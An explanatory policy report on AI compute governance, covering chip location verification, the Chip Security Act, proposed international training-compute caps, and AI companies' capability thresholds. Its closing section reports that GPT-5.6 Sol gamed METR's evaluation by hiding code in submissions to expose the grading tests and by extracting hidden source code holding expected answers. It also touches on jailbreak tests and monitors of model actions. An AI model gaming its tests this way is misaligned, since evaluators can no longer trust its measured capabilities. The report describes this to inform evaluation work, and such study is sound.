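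Timing also reveals little while chips are in shipping or warehouses, because a server in a crate cannot reply. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes this limit and adds that smugglers often redirect chips at this stage. To address this, American authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments they considered risky, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025).

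The more basic limit is that knowing where a chip is reveals little about who is using it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be serving an American company's regional customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. The chip would pass a location check in either case. The check leaves out the user, as the cadastral map left out grazing rights, and only the records of rented computing discussed in the previous section would supply that information.

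Researchers have also tried to infer which chips a developer used from the model itself. When a developer first fills a model with random numbers, the pattern depends on how many processor blocks the chip has, which is 132 for Nvidia's Hopper chips and 148 or 152 for its Blackwell chips. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained using* reports that a group called UnemploymentLabs matched such patterns in DeepSeek V4 and several other Chinese models to Blackwell, a generation that American companies may not sell to China. The match shows which family of chip the developer used, but not whether the chips were in China or rented abroad, where their use could have been legal.

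### The CSET study

*Tracking AI Chips*, by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET, September 2026), is the most thorough assessment of these methods. It compares them on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. Ping-based checks and physical inspections ranked above other geolocation methods, inventory software, video inspections, and inspections in which the owner mails the chip to an examiner.

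They recommend a central ping-based system, with inspectors who investigate the leads it produces. A companion cost-benefit analysis found that pings were more cost-effective than inspections, and that the advantage grows as companies install more chips. According to the study, the cost is "feasible but non-trivial", and the system would generate leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it has significant shortcomings that have received too little attention in the debate.

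That is a more guarded view than the early $1 million estimate would suggest, and a rough calculation shows why. If one chip in a thousand failed to reply in a given month for an innocent reason, 20.2 million chips would produce about 20,000 false leads a month. Smugglers taking 140,000 chips a year would add about 12,000 real cases a month. Officials could narrow the search by looking for whole racks that stop replying together, since smugglers usually move complete servers. Even so, somebody has to visit the data centres, and Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes BIS as extremely short of resources.

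The visits themselves can be quick. If 5 percent of a data centre's chips are missing and an inspector picks 59 entries from the registry at random, the chance of hitting at least one missing chip is

1 − 0.95^59 ≈ 0.95

If only 1 percent of the chips are missing, the inspector needs to check about 300 entries. This assumes the inspector chooses the entries and makes each chip sign a fresh number, instead of reading a label that somebody could have moved to another machine.

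CSET also suggests letting each company choose its own method at first, so that industry can test several before BIS decides whether to require one. But it recommends that a single body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, be responsible for knowing where every chip ought to be, even after several changes of owner. It says a third party certified by BIS should operate the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest.

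Nvidia's own system does not meet that last condition. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that the system times messages between customers' chips and servers that Nvidia runs, and that it began as an optional update. TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını* reports that Huang told the Senate the company was now introducing an anti-smuggling technology called Fleet Intelligence. A voluntary tool lets honest customers prove where their chips are, but a smuggler won't install it, and a chip's failure to reply would be suspicious only if all other customers' chips had to reply.

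### The Chip Security Act

Congress has spent a year and a half on a bill that would require some kind of check on chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act on 9 May 2025, and a bipartisan group introduced a House version on 15 May (AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). High-performance chips and servers that already need export licences would also need a "chip security mechanism" before export, and exporters would have to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering. For many chips already in use, a firmware update would be enough, according to AI Frontiers.

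The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a slower version in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the two texts as a self-described amateur, and found that most of the deadlines had grown:

| Requirement | May 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic mechanism on exported chips | 180 days after enactment | 1 year |
| Rule on reporting failed checks and tampering | 180 days | 1 year |
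| Assessment of stronger mechanisms | 1 year | 2 years |
| Requiring the stronger mechanisms | Mandatory if appropriate | Optional, within 2 more years |

If the bill became law in December 2026, stronger mechanisms might not be required until the end of 2030. Rehman suspects pressure from the Semiconductor Industry Association but offers no evidence.

The bill lets the Commerce Department choose among several mechanisms, including "periodic on-site audits", and doesn't require pings. That flexibility accommodates data centres with no internet connection and is close to CSET's advice to begin with several methods. Rehman objects that "periodic" audits need not be random, so an owner who knows the date can put the missing chips back for the day. The text does permit this, although the department could make its audits unannounced.

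The requirement also applies when someone exports a chip or transfers it abroad. Read literally, it leaves out chips already in foreign data centres until they next change hands. A register that began this way would be like a cadastral map showing only the fields sold since the survey started.

The Korea Times reported that by late November 2026 the act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill, alongside the AI Overwatch Act. Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the chip bills on 3 December, the day of Huang's testimony, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thought President Trump would have to sign almost anything in a defence bill, and Brendan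 Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass at up to 65 percent. The two chambers were still negotiating at that point.

### Objections from Nvidia and Beijing

In the summer of 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, claiming that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (Schneier (2025), in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). Nvidia denied it. Its chief security officer, David Reber, published a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware", which argued that a secret way into a chip is always a vulnerability. *Nvidia has built location tracking tech that uses the 'confidential computing capabilities'*, in PC Gamer, reports that the company had built a location tool within months. The tool is compatible with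 Reber's statement if customers install it knowingly. A legal requirement to install it would be harder to reconcile with the statement, at least for a Chinese buyer.

Supporters of the bill reply that it requires no kill switch. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that campaigns for it, adds that Nvidia agrees it can implement location checks in software, and that location data would stay with the companies, which would notify the government only about credible evidence of diversion or tampering. Keeping the data with the companies answers the worry about a live feed to American agencies, but it partly conflicts with CSET's finding that one body should track every chip through all its owners. If each company keeps its own data, a chip can go untracked when one company sells it to another.

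A more practical worry is that a monitoring system can expose the machines it monitors. In October 2026 the security firm Lava found more than 12,000 chips, belonging to nearly 300 organizations, whose model, identifier and level of use anyone on the internet could read without a password through an Nvidia monitoring tool (The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*). Operators had installed the tool to monitor their own equipment. Lava also found a flaw that let outsiders crash the monitoring, which Nvidia then fixed.

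Without the same leak, no one would know about 32 export-controlled B300s at Chinese internet addresses. Lava cautioned that the chips might have been elsewhere, with their traffic passing through China, and said it had not established any violation. A timed reply could have settled whether the chips were in China if a landmark had been close enough.

A ping system could be built to reveal much less than Lava saw, since it needs only a signature and a time. But the registry behind it would still be sensitive. With a complete list of who owns which chips and which buildings they are in, a competitor could see how fast a company was expanding, and a saboteur would know where to go.

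Some buyers may avoid registries and location checks by choosing chips that nobody tracks. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* asks whether built-in controls would preserve foreign trust in American technology, and rebuilding.tech's *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* warns that broad restrictions push demand towards other suppliers. That warning can also support tracking, because officials who could verify a chip's location would have less reason to restrict sales to whole countries, as BIS did in November with Malaysia and Singapore. An honest Malaysian buyer might well prefer a tracked chip to a long wait for a licence. Nobody has evidence yet on how buyers would choose, because no seller has had to offer a tracked chip.

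### Other uses for the same record

The Chip Security Act would allow, but not require, the Commerce Department to record the location and end user of every exported advanced chip. Rehman wants the record to be mandatory, partly because it could later help governments verify an AI treaty. Others would go further and let the government shut down misused chips remotely, an idea Kellerman discusses with some unease. A location check alone can't shut down a chip, but a secret key in every chip and a required connection to an outside server are two of the parts a shutdown system would need.

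Scott's map of Jewish residents in Amsterdam is an extreme example of what officials can do with records that others collected for ordinary purposes. Chip registries pose a much smaller danger because they describe equipment, most of it owned by large companies. But a change of purpose could still hurt anyone who relied on the original one. A Malaysian operator might register its chips to prove that it isn't smuggling, then find years later that officials use the same entry to decide whether it may train a model.

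An American export record would also give treaty inspectors only part of what they need. It would leave out the chips in American data centres and those that Huawei makes and sells in China. Governments that wanted to limit training everywhere would have to count those chips too, and share the results with one another.

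## Proposed international caps on training compute

Several authors have drafted international agreements that would forbid any training run above a fixed number of operations, using a shared count of chips to enforce the limit. No government has adopted such a cap. The laws described so far require a developer whose model crosses a compute threshold to report, test or publish something, whereas a developer that reached one of these caps would have to stop training.

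### Four proposals

The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit. MIRI's staff expect superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. The draft proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards it, possibly for decades. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would stop training above a limit. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) and *A Narrow Path* (Miotti et al., 2025) call for hard caps on the compute used to train and run AI.

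Koopmanschap and Barten compared the figures:

| Proposal | Training banned above (FLOP) | Training licensed or monitored above (FLOP) | Speed banned above (FLOP/s) | Speed licensed or monitored above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | None | 1.6 × 10^16 (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 |
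| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 |

The 10^25 figure in the table's second row is doubtful. In their discussion of thresholds, Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it only as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite as a trigger for closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap worked on both papers, so the table may well reflect what the group intended. But most of their argument is about how to revise and enforce a limit, whatever its initial value.

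The highest and lowest bans differ by a factor of a thousand. Aguirre's was above every training run publicly known when the essay appeared in March 2025, so it would have stopped only larger successors. In mid-2025, 50 to 100 models, including DeepSeek-V3, were already above the MIRI cap. Their owners could keep running them but could not train another on the same scale. MIRI estimates that a run at the cap would cost about a million dollars.

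MIRI explained its choice in a post on the forum LessWrong. Its staff would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can test a model before it exists, and by then it may be too late to contain it. They also say that nobody knows how many operations it takes to train a superintelligence. Scaling laws predict a model's loss, which is hard to translate into abilities, and they assume that training methods and data stay the same. MIRI's staff compare the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, where the sensible thing is to brake. They also expected an agreement to take one or two years to come into force, by which time 10^24 operations would be enough to train a more capable model.

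A developer planning a training run of between 10^22 and 10^24 operations would hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the total before training. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to approve the run in person at the data centre. A separate cap of 10^23 operations would apply to further training of existing models. Anyone can download the weights of many of these models, so inspectors cannot stop people from using them, but they might prevent large modifications.

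Aguirre wants to keep AI from operating too quickly as well as from becoming too powerful, which is why that proposal also limits speed. A cluster running at the speed limit would reach the training cap in

10^27 / 10^20 = 10^7 seconds

or about 116 days. Under Miotti's figures the same sum gives 10^8 seconds, more than three years, so the speed limit would normally stop a developer first.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* describe how a cap could be phased in. The American government would first ask companies to pause any run that might exceed the cap, and then require them to register runs above 10^25 operations. A cluster of about 1,000 H100s would need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep running. A new international agency could later lower the limits to compensate for better algorithms, or raise them if that seemed safe. A distilled model's total would include the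 compute used to train the larger model it was distilled from, which the European Union leaves out.

### How quickly efficiency gains use up a cap

All of these authors expect better methods to erode a fixed limit. Suppose the compute needed for some fixed capability falls by a factor of g every year. A capability that takes C₀ operations today will take

C(t) = C₀ / g^t

operations after t years. The requirement has fallen by a factor R when g^t = R, which happens after

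t = ln R / ln g

years. If a capability first needed 10^26 operations and the cap is 10^24, R is 100. At g = 3 the capability fits under the cap after 4.61 / 1.10 ≈ 4.2 years.

A cluster too small for anyone to monitor makes a harder test. Scher and colleagues would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s alone. Running at 40 percent of their rated 16-bit speed for a year, 16 H100s perform

16 × (9.9 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7) ≈ 2 × 10^23 FLOP

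so a capability that first needed 10^26 operations comes within their reach when R is 500.

| Yearly factor g | Years until a 10^26 capability fits under 10^24 | Years until 16 H100s can train it in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| 6 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
| 16 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| 60 | 1.1 | 1.5 |

Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50 percent of rated speed. At that rate, 16 H100s reach 10^24 operations in two years instead of five.

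### Where the estimates come from

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) reports that published estimates of g range from 3 to 60. A cap might last four years at the low estimate or one year at the high estimate, so it matters how researchers arrived at these figures.

The low figure comes from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues collected more than 200 evaluations of language models published between 2012 and 2023. Each evaluation measured how well a model predicted standard texts. They fitted a scaling law in which a given amount of compute counts for more with each passing year, and found that the compute needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. This gives

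g = 2^(12/8) ≈ 2.8

Their 95 percent interval for the halving time, roughly five to 14 months, corresponds to values of g from 5.3 down to 1.8.

The high figures come from an informal analysis that Aaron Scher, the lead author of the MIRI treaty, posted in December 2025. He combined Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with scores on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which averages several tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding. For each score level, he tracked the least compute that any model had used so far to reach it. Between 2023 and 2025, that minimum fell by a factor of 16 to 60 a year. He warned that the analysis was quick and might contain major mistakes.

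Ho and colleagues measured prediction error, which mostly reflects pre-training, while Scher used test scores, which also benefit from reinforcement learning, better data and imitation of stronger models. Scher also looked at a shorter and more recent period, and tracked the record holders rather than fitting a trend to the whole field. The record holders are the right models to watch for a cap, because a single dangerous model below the cap defeats it. But developers also train models to do well on popular tests, so some of the measured improvement probably has little to do with danger.

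### Whether the gains would continue under a cap

Neither estimate predicts what would happen under a cap. Researchers made the measured gains while the industry's computing power was growing rapidly, and nobody has observed the rate of gains without that growth. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to separate the contributions of compute and researchers in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), using data on four leading AI companies from 2014 to 2024, but the results were inconclusive. One of their models implied that extra researchers could make up for missing compute, while the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, implied that they could not.

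Some gains may also appear only at large scale. Hans Gundlach and colleagues tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) by removing well-known innovations from small models one at a time. These experiments and a survey of other work accounted for less than a hundredfold gain, while Ho's method implies a gain of about 22,000-fold over the same period. Most of the difference came from the switch from older recurrent networks to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage grows with compute, and they concluded that progress in small models had been much slower than people assumed.

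This finding is the best evidence that a cap would slow AI progress, but it supports a cap of 10^24 operations less strongly than a much lower one. A training run of that size already gets most of the transformer's benefit, and OpenAI used only about a third as many operations to train GPT-3 in 2020. The finding also doesn't rule out the discovery of another design as important as the transformer.

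A cap might also prevent experiments that researchers need to find better methods. In 2025 Peter Barnett, who also works at MIRI, catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute their inventors had used. About half would have been possible under a limit of eight H100s, or with no more operations than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019. Among the innovations that required more compute, the amount needed roughly doubled each year. Researchers could therefore keep finding improvements that require little compute under any of these caps, but they could not check at full scale which ones work for larger models.

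The evidence suggests that gains would slow under a cap, but not that they would stop. If a cap halved ln g, all the times in the table would double. The 4.2 years at threefold progress would become 8.4, and the 1.1 years at sixtyfold progress would become 2.2.

### Lower caps and smaller clusters

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest that an expert panel regularly test models on a broad set of capabilities and lower the cap when a model matches an earlier one with fewer operations. They also want a substantial safety margin, because capability tests are still imprecise. Regular adjustment is a sensible response to efficiency gains, but the panel would find out that the cap was too high only after somebody had reached the capability with less compute.

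Scher and colleagues would let the head of the coalition's technical body change the limits immediately in an emergency. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it, so either government could veto a lasting reduction. Emergency changes would still be much faster than the procedures for changing the MTOPS limits or the European threshold.

A smaller cluster is also enough to break a lower cap. The MIRI draft would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s to be in a facility declared to the coalition and open to inspectors. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and have a combined total processing performance (TPP) of about 253,000. The TPP threshold in BIS's 2026 rule on rented computing is 12 million, 47 times as high.

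Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters and move them into declared sites. Large data centres could stay in place and in private ownership. Owners of smaller clusters might have to send their chips to a larger site and use them over the internet, as cloud customers do. Governments would update a register of chips every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any. The coalition would treat a broken chip as a working one until inspectors had certified its destruction, which would close the loophole for falsely scrapped chips discussed in the previous section.

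Once the chips were in one place, inspectors could watch them with cameras, measure their power use and network traffic, and rerun a sample of declared work to see whether it gave the same result. They would mainly need to tell whether the chips were running existing models, which the agreement allows, or training new ones. If they could not tell, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Al Ramiah and colleagues propose building some of this control into the chips. In one design, a secure processor sealed in with each chip attaches a receipt to every intermediate result, recording how many operations went into it. Adding up the receipts gives the total for a finished model. The hardware would take several years to develop. A simpler scheme gives each chip a budget of operations, and its owner has to apply for a new licence once the budget is used up. Manufacturers could introduce that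 within a year through firmware updates, but a skilled owner might tamper with the firmware or forge a licence.

Developers could also divide a run among many small clusters. Five clusters of 16 H100s could together perform 10^24 operations in a year. The MIRI draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, if the links between machines exceed 25 gigabits per second, or if they work together on a job. The five clusters would therefore break the rule, but inspectors would have to find them. The draft also limits the total memory of an unmonitored cluster, which makes it harder to train a large model in pieces. But training across distant sites is getting easier. Al Ramiah and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that needed only about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between machines and produced comparable models.

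### The size at which detection fails

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: stopping monitored facilities from breaking the rules, getting new chips into monitored facilities, and finding undeclared facilities. They conclude that finding undeclared facilities becomes impossible first as the amount of compute needed for a violation falls. The other two tasks remain manageable for longer because inspectors can switch off a monitored facility whatever its size, and only a few factories make new chips.

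Satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts, the power used by roughly 10,000 H100s. What gives them away is cooling equipment. Ten thousand H100s fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but need large chiller plants or an array of cooling towers. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, so such a building stands out. Smaller facilities look increasingly ordinary:

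| H100s | Approximate power | Cooling equipment | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on hospitals and hotels | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units; the chips fit in a 12-metre container | 10 months |

A facility with 1,000 H100s, which satellites would probably miss, could break the MIRI cap in a month. The same chips would need about 80 years to reach the 10^27 operations at which Aguirre and Miotti set their bans. Both times assume the chips run at 40 percent of rated speed, as before. A cap of 10^27 is much easier to enforce for now, but if it has to be lowered to offset efficiency gains, it would reach 10^24 in 6.3 years at g = 3 and 1.7 years at g = 60.

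Electricity records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 megawatts, few enough that inspectors could visit them. But a site drawing 0.1 megawatts looks like any of millions of mid-sized commercial customers.

The 10-megawatt figure rests on only one open-source program for recognizing data centres in satellite images, which found every facility above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed the four below. Intelligence agencies can probably do better, but the figure assumes that nobody is trying to hide, and even a facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s might escape detection if it were deliberately concealed. Scher and colleagues expect that 10,000 chips will be fairly easy to find, that 1,000 may not be, and that fewer than 100 could be quite difficult. MIRI concedes that a cluster of 16 "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

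The draft therefore also offers whistleblowers protection and asylum, and lets a government request an inspection of a suspicious site, with access within 24 hours. But an executive council, initially made up of the United States and China, must approve each inspection by consensus. Read literally, this lets either country block an inspection on its own territory, although a refusal would arouse suspicion.

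If every new chip went straight to a monitored site, inspectors would need only one search, for the chips that already existed when the agreement began. That search would still have to include the many chips with no known owner.

### Limits on research

If inspectors cannot find clusters below a certain size, lowering the cap eventually stops working. The remaining option is to slow the efficiency gains. Barnett thinks governments would probably need some restrictions on research to restrain AI for more than a few months.

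Scher and colleagues give three reasons for restricting research as well as compute. First, steady algorithmic progress, which they estimate at threefold a year, would shrink the clusters that inspectors have to monitor by the same factor. Second, some advances come in jumps. The transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress, and a similar jump might come without warning during the agreement. Third, an entirely different approach to AI might need far fewer chips.

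The draft would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, allows training outside monitored sites, or improves AI chips and the methods for making them. The coalition would classify each topic as controlled or prohibited. Researchers could continue controlled work under supervision, but nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted if it did not advance general abilities. That boundary would be difficult to draw, because a better way of training a diagnostic model may also work for a general one.

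Officials would interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. The authors consider this feasible because they estimate that the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 technical staff, though about 70,000 people attend the wider field's main conferences. They cite as a precedent the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even if a private researcher discovered it.

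The draft agreement would also restrict training runs above 10^22 operations to a list of approved techniques. This would keep the cap useful as a limit on capability by preventing new techniques from getting more capability out of the same compute. Prussian foresters similarly changed what they were measuring to fit the measure when they replanted their forests to match the standard tree. Governments chose compute because they could count it without examining anyone's ideas, but enforcing the list would require them to examine the techniques used in each large run.

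### What could not be reversed

Barnett asks which developments would leave governments unable to restrain AI later, even if they wanted to. Some developments could be undone. For example, governments that refuse international inspections may change their minds, and engineers can fix a monitoring system that someone has learned to cheat. Barnett considers it difficult, though perhaps possible, to recover from the spread of untracked chips, cheap training across many sites, or society's growing dependence on AI.

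Barnett describes continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse, because people cannot unlearn a published method. Barnett says the same of new approaches to AI that need much less compute, and of the development or release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett includes models that could help build a more dangerous successor in this last category.

A dangerous model would be a problem even if its developer never released it. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary disk, so a developer could delete its model and still be unable to prove to a rival government that no copy remained. Training may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a few chips can run the trained model. Governments would then have to monitor small clusters and what people do with them, which a cap on training is meant to avoid. Barnett concludes that governments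 should begin tracking chips early, while it is still fairly cheap, even if they have not decided to restrain anything.

### Whether the costs are worth it

Scher and colleagues accept that their agreement would have serious drawbacks. The world would give up useful AI, the United States would lose its lead, inspectors might learn industrial and military secrets, and a government could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. They also say that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They defend the agreement on the grounds that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10 percent, and that governments impose strict rules on nuclear power to prevent accidents that are far less likely and would kill far fewer people.

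They argue that the present course carries a greater risk of authoritarian rule than the caps would. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed its owners, perhaps one to ten people would control it.

Much of this depends on the 10 percent risk estimate. Someone who put the risk at 0.1 percent could still support tracking chips, as Barnett recommends, but would have little reason to stop training for decades or tell researchers what they may study.

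Some critics accept the risk but doubt the remedy. One reader of the MIRI post thought 10^20 operations, about 27 hours on a single H100, might be enough to train a superintelligence. The reader argued that nobody could realistically enforce a limit that low, so a plan should not depend on it. Another reader expected political resistance, because the proposed cap is a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the Californian one. On this view, enforcement would become more intrusive with each step, as inspectors moved from a few hundred large data centres to server rooms and finally had to watch home computers.

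Scher and colleagues agree about where that leads. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and call doing so "certainly not morally desirable". They hope that limits on research will stop the process long before such monitoring is needed. Even imperfect limits could delay it for years. If they held g, the factor by which the compute needed for a capability falls each year, to 1.5, a hundredfold fall would take about 11 years. At 1.2 it would take 25. But a halt of several decades would require g to stay close to 1 the whole time, including in secret government laboratories, and inspectors cannot measure g in research they don't know about.

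## Capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks

MIRI's staff would have preferred to limit what a model can do, but settled for a cap on operations. AI companies have mostly chosen capability thresholds instead. Each company describes an ability that would make a model dangerous, tests its models for that ability, and promises stronger safeguards for any model that has it. Anthropic published the first framework of this kind in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*.

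Heim and Koessler would use compute as a first filter, then apply such tests. A model's ability to help make a weapon is closer to the harm than a count of operations. But people may well disagree about whether that help is "significant", whereas two people with the same data sheet will get the same figure for training compute.

### From a written definition to a safeguard

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July has four thresholds. Anthropic calls the two for chemical and biological weapons CB-1 and CB-2.

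| Threshold | A model crosses it if |
|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | It can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as a science degree, to make and use chemical or biological weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | It can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit |
| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | People rely on it so much, and it can act covertly enough, that it could plausibly commit sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe much more likely |
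| Automated research | It can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a comparable cost, or AI doubles the pace of AI progress |

The last definition is the closest to a numerical threshold. Anthropic gives the example of a normal year in which developers use three times as much compute and their methods become three times as efficient, a ninefold gain. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Anthropic would also need to find it plausible that AI had caused much of the acceleration, because hiring more people or buying more chips could cause it too.

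Anthropic's policy does not specify which tests decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Until October 2024 the company named some of them in advance. Staff must now make a reasoned case from whatever evidence they consider best, because the most accurate tests change too often for the board to approve them beforehand. In-house experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board, must approve it only if the case relies heavily on the argument that competitors' models pose much the same risk anyway.

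OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two capability levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. For a Critical model, it also requires safeguards during development, whether or not it plans a release. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of OpenAI leaders, recommends which safeguards are needed.

Both companies therefore follow the same steps: a definition, tests, a judgement and a set of safeguards. Only the tests produce numbers, and neither company's definitions mention a test score.

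### GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level

OpenAI used the Critical level for the first time on 1 September 2026, for GPT-6 Astra's cyberattack abilities. A model reaches that level if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a broad goal. In August, OpenAI had said that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out the Critical level.

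OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on this test than the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. Experts then had Astra attack a hardened browser and operating system. It wrote a file that let it run commands on the computer of anyone who opened the file in the browser, and it combined several flaws in the operating system to get from an ordinary user's account to full control.

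These results are impressive, but they don't by themselves show that the definition was met. The definition refers to "many" critical systems, while OpenAI publicly describes a handful and doesn't explain how many would be enough. OpenAI took the cautious reading and decided that the evidence as a whole met the definition.

OpenAI also had to decide whether its safeguards were good enough. It trained Astra to refuse harmful requests more reliably. In jailbreak tests, which try to trick a model into giving forbidden help, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. Filters are meant to catch the attempts that Astra doesn't refuse, and other software monitors the model's reasoning and actions and stops those that look unauthorized. At first, only a small group of testers got the full cyber abilities. OpenAI judged that these safeguards sufficiently minimized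 the risk, and it began releasing Astra to selected customers two days later. A model rated Critical can therefore still be released, under added conditions.

### Claude Opus 5.5 above CB-1 and below CB-2

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 later the same month and treats it as having crossed CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic (2026) explains why in its Transparency Hub summary.

The company treats Opus 5.5 as having crossed the threshold for known weapons because the model is about as capable as earlier ones that it had treated the same way as a precaution. In discussing Claude Mythos 5.1, a model from earlier that month, the company had said that it is hard to be fully confident whether any model crosses this threshold. The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, programs that screen conversations in real time and block dangerous ones.

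To assess the risk from novel weapons, Anthropic asked outside experts and its own staff whether the model could take a leading specialist's place. The experts who tested Opus 5.5 found that it struggled to come up with new ideas. It sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it had relied on their abstracts, and it made errors that non-specialists did not notice. Anthropic concluded that the model could not replace a specialist.

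It nevertheless restricts Opus 5.5's help with biology research that people could use for good or ill. Claude Sonnet 5.5, a cheaper model that is also above CB-1 and below CB-2, has narrower restrictions because it is weaker at this kind of work. Treating the two models differently is probably sensible, but it means the company is using a finer scale of its own, and outsiders can compare a company's conduct only with its published thresholds.

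It was easier to decide whether Opus 5.5 had reached the threshold for automated research. The model scored 55.8 percent on a test built from engineering problems that Anthropic's staff had already solved, far below the 85 percent that Anthropic thinks a model able to replace its researchers would score. However, Anthropic chose both the problems and the 85 percent figure.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

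The best-known attempt to put general ability on a single scale comes from METR, a non-profit in California that tests AI models. It gives a model software tasks and estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task that the model completes half the time. The length of a task is the time that a skilled person needs for it. METR fits a curve of the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where p is the chance of success on a task of length t, β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, p is one half.

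In June 2026, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR scored such attempts:

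| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

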